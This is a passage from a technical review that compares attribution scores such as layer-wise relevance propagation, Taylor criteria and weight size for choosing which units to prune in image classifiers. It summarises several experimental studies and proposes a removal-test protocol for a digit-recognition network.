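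The second experiment involved no retraining and is a better test of the scores. Yeom and colleagues kept only the output units for three randomly chosen ImageNet classes, ranked the filters using ten images per class, and averaged the results over 20 choices of classes. Across pruning rates, relevance's largest leads over weight size were 27 points on VGG16, 48 on ResNet-18 and 30 on ResNet-50. Its largest leads over the Taylor criterion were 10, 62 and 52 points, respectively. On a cats-versus-dogs task with ten images of each animal, accuracy stayed close to 100% as they removed more filters by relevance, except for an unexplained temporary dip on VGG16 in two of 20 repetitions.

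These networks had been trained on a thousand classes but now had to distinguish only two or three, so many of their filters served classes that were no longer present. A network that still has to recognise all ten digits has no filters left over from dropped classes. The experiments also removed only the lowest-ranked filters, so they show that relevance can identify filters a network can do without, but not that the highest-ranked filters matter most.

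The positive-only rule is better suited to finding filters that matter for none of the remaining classes than to explaining a decision. As described earlier, it gives similar maps for different classes. That is less of a problem when looking for such filters, but it would make the rule a poor choice for finding units that matter for "7" but not for "1".

The comparison also mixes two questions, which layers to prune and which filters to remove within a layer. Relevance and weight size took filters mainly from layers near the output, while the Taylor and gradient criteria took more from lower layers. Conservation affects the choice of layer because it gives every layer the same total relevance. In the example network, each convolutional layer would divide that total among 64 channels and each fully connected layer among 512 units, so the average channel would get eight times as much as the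 average fully connected unit. Ranking all the units together would therefore tend to remove fully connected units first, which ranking each layer separately avoids.

#### Two different sets of dispensable units

Yeom and colleagues also trained small fully connected networks to sort points in a plane into two or four classes. Each network had three hidden layers of 1,000 units. They removed 1,000 of the 3,000 units without retraining and repeated each test 50 times. Choosing which units to remove by weight size best preserved accuracy on the training points when there was one reference point per class, but choosing by relevance was best with five or more.

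Removing the units ranked lowest by relevance or by weight size left the boundaries between the classes largely intact, but the two rankings led to different units being removed. Their lowest 250 units overlapped by between 0.2% and 10%, depending on the task. Two random sets of 250 units out of 3,000 would overlap by about 8%. In a network this redundant, the fact that a set of units can be removed harmlessly doesn't show that they are the only units the network can do without.

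Relevance was also the most stable of the criteria that depend on data. When Yeom and colleagues changed the ten reference points per class, about 93% of the 250 highest-ranked units stayed the same under relevance, compared with 64% to 76% under the gradient and 46% to 51% under the Taylor criterion.

### Recalculating after each removal

Removing a unit changes the activations above it and can switch later units on or off, so the remaining units' attribution scores go out of date. In the DeepLIFT example, the class score is 1 − ReLU(1 − M − N). If M and N each have an activation of 0.8, the ReLU unit is off, the class score is 1, and both gradients are zero. Removing M raises the ReLU unit's input to 0.2, which lowers the class score to 0.8 and raises activation times gradient for N to 0.8. A ranking from the intact network would put both units at the bottom, even though removing both would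 reduce the class score to zero. Recalculating the attribution scores after removing M shows that the class score now depends on N.

Yeom and colleagues' method starts from a value of 1, so when a unit is removed, its share passes to the remaining units. This is another reason to recalculate the scores. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* reports that fixed rankings did clearly worse than the oracle and recommends re-estimating importance after every round of pruning.

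Recalculating relevance does not always help. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025), in *An Accuracy-Aware Extension to LRP-Based Pruning for CNNs*, compared Yeom and colleagues' method with a version that calculates relevance only once. They pruned four ImageNet networks for pairs of randomly chosen classes, with 30 reference images per class and no retraining. Recalculating improved the results on both versions of VGG16 but made them slightly worse on both ResNets.

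They attribute this to a chain reaction. If a round of pruning damages "cat" more than "dog", less signal reaches the "cat" output, so less relevance flows back from it and the filters that support "cat" fall in the ranking. The next round removes some of those filters, which damages "cat" further, until the network gives the same answer for every image. Starting every image with a relevance of 1, as Yeom and colleagues describe, should make the damaged class lose less relevance than starting from its falling score.

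Yasui and colleagues break the chain by checking accuracy after each round. They use the harmonic mean of the class accuracies,

$$A=\frac{n}{\sum_{c=1}^{n}1/A_c}$$

where *n* is the number of classes and *A_c* the accuracy on class *c*. If any class has zero accuracy, they set *A* to zero. Two classes at 90% give *A* = 0.90, while one at 100% and one at 80% give 0.89. If *A* falls after a round, the procedure undoes the round and tries again with half as many filters. If removing even a single filter lowers *A*, it tries up to ten low-ranked filters and removes the one that leaves *A* highest.

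The table shows the average accuracy as the share of filters removed rises from zero to 95%, over five random seeds.

| Network | Relevance with accuracy checks | Relevance, recalculated | Relevance, calculated once | Weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 86.4% | 74.9% | 71.9% | 42.9% |
| VGG16 with batch normalisation | 83.9% | 75.2% | 69.8% | 39.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 85.0% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 43.9% |
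| ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 79.6% | 80.8% | 36.2% |

The checks helped the weaker class most. In two VGG16 runs, adding them to recalculated relevance raised the average accuracy on whichever class was doing worse from 49% to 79% and from 40% to 83%. The methods also ranked in the same order on a set of chest X-rays used to test pneumonia recognition.

When Yasui and colleagues added the same checks to pruning by weight size on VGG16, the result rose from 42.9% to 81.2%, and relevance's lead over weight size shrank from 32 points to 5. Measuring the effect of each removal therefore eliminated most of the better score's advantage. A digit network is small enough to measure this way throughout, though doing so takes more computing time.

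### Removing channels from either end of the ranking

Achtibat and colleagues took 250 ImageNet images that VGG16 classified with a probability above 50%. For each image, they ranked the channels of one layer (the last convolutional layer has 512) by their relevance to the predicted class. They then set the channels to zero one after another, starting with the most positive relevance in one run and the most negative in the other, and tracked the class's output as a share of its original value.

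| Fall in the class's output | Channels removed, most positive first | Channels removed, most negative first | Channels that hold the same share of positive relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 14 | 508 | 58 |
| 90% | 16 | 509 | 74 |
| 95% | 20 | 510 | 100 |

Removing channels with negative relevance usually raised the output at first, as it should if those channels were evidence against the class. The output then stayed high until only a few channels were left. About 300 of the 512 channels did not contribute to a typical prediction.

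The relevance scores were better at ordering the channels than at predicting how much the output would fall when channels were removed. The 58 most relevant channels held 85% of the positive relevance, but removing only 14 cut the output by 85%. Three fully connected layers follow these channels, so removing several channels at once may have switched off units in those layers that would have stayed active if fewer had been removed.

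The order of removal mattered less in the first convolutional layer and in a middle one. In these layers, the output fell more slowly when Achtibat and colleagues removed the most positive channels first, and started to fall sooner when they removed the most negative first. They suggest that many classes share the simple features in these layers and that other channels can partly replace those features. The early layers of a digit network may behave the same way.

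Relevance also distinguished between whole layers of a ResNet-34. One layer held about 52% of the relevance, and removing its channels greatly reduced the network's confidence. Another held about 0.6%, and the average confidence stayed above 80% even with all its channels set to zero, because the network's shortcut connections carry information around that layer.

A separate example shows that relevant channels are not always necessary. In a picture of a safe with a watermark, Achtibat and colleagues found the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark and set them to zero one by one. The channels had helped the network recognise the safe, but it could still recognise it without them.

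The test with 250 images didn't include removing channels in random order for comparison, and for each image it ranked and removed channels using that image alone. It also tracked only the predicted class. With 508 channels gone, the network has lost most of its evidence for other classes too, so a high output for the predicted class on these images doesn't mean it would still reject an image of something else.

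### Is weight size as good a guide?

Weight size takes less computation than any attribution score because it needs no images. But in a ReLU network, a unit's weights can change size without affecting the network's output. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect. Every class score stays the same, but the unit now ranks higher by incoming weight size. Its activation times gradient doesn't change, because the activation doubles and the gradient halves.

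In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weight's size predicts its importance in LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, using CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Their "neurons" are single weights, not units, so each deletion removes one connection. They ranked the weights once by size and once by how much deleting each one changed accuracy. The largest tenth included at most about 25% of the most important tenth. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%, so size predicted importance only weakly.

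Large weights mattered more as a group. Adding the same small amount to the largest tenth of the weights in ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 for a random tenth. Chen and colleagues also deleted the largest tenth and retrained the remaining weights, but the networks did not recover their accuracy. When they deleted narrower bands of large weights from the ResNets, the networks nearly recovered from losing any band except the one around the top 0.1%.

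The overlap figures are most reliable for LeNet-5, because deleting one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise. Chen and colleagues also warn that failure to recover may partly reflect a general loss of capacity, and they do not estimate how much the results vary. The pruning comparisons above give more direct evidence about whole units. So do the digit networks of Dixit and colleagues, where weight size was almost unrelated to the Shapley value in small networks trained without regularisation.

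### A test for a digit network

A researcher could test an attribution method on the example network as follows.

To study why the network calls some images 7, a suitable target for attribution is the network's score for "7" minus its highest score for any other digit. The attribution baseline should match the value that replaces a unit's activation when the unit is removed. If removal means setting a unit to its mean activation, its attribution score should be the gradient times the difference from that mean, and the mean should come from images of all ten digits.

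The researcher then ranks the units of each layer on one set of images, for example 100 of each digit held back from training, and tests their removal on the standard test set. A ranking that depends partly on quirks of the first set will do worse on the second. The researcher should keep the scores' signs and multiply activation by gradient on each image before averaging. Running the test both with a fixed order and with scores recalculated after each removal would show how much the order depends on the units still present.

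The attribution ranking should be compared with at least 100 random orders and with rankings by average activation on 7s and by weight size. For a small network, it should also be compared with a ranking by the effect of removing each unit, measured on the first set of images. That takes only 1,216 removals, so an attribution score is of limited use here unless it comes close to this ranking or is better for choosing groups of units.

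The researcher removes the top-scoring units and, in a separate test, keeps only those units and replaces the rest. The researcher repeats both tests for several numbers of units, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of a layer's 64 channels. The two tests can give different answers.

| | Keeping only the top units works | Keeping only the top units fails |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the top units does harm | The network needs these units, and they are enough | The network needs these units and others too |
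| Removing the top units does little harm | These units are enough, but others can replace them | The ranking missed the important units, or the work is spread widely |

For both tests, the results should include accuracy on 7s, accuracy on the other nine digits, and the number of other digits that the network mistakes for 7s. The last figure matters because a change can make the network favour a class on every image, as Zhang found when restoring weights to a pruned transformer. Restoring weights chosen by their signed gradients made the network much more likely to predict the class, including on images of other classes, where the increase was 60 to 88 percentage points. Restoring weights in the components that the class normally relied on reversed 93% of the damage to its probability (on a log scale). Restoring an equal number in random components, or in those that other classes relied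 on, reversed at most 42%.

Finally, the researcher should repeat everything on about ten networks trained from different random starts. Unit 12 in one network has no counterpart in another, so the researcher should measure how well each ranking does within each network and compare those results.

The studies so far have each met only some of these conditions.

| Study | Rival rankings in the removal test | Removed the top units | Kept the top units | Reported classes separately | Repeated the training |
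|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues, image classifiers | Weight size, gradient, Taylor | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yasui and colleagues | Weight size | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Achtibat and colleagues | Reverse order only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Melander and colleagues | Activation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dixit and colleagues | None | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dhamdhere and colleagues | Activation, gradient, influence | Yes | No | No | No |

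Yeom et al. and Yasui et al. ranked filters on reference images and tested the pruned networks on other images. Only two of the tests used digit networks. The network Dixit et al. used had no convolutional layers. Shrikumar et al. (2018) used a convolutional network, but they reset the units whose activations had changed most, not those with the largest contributions.
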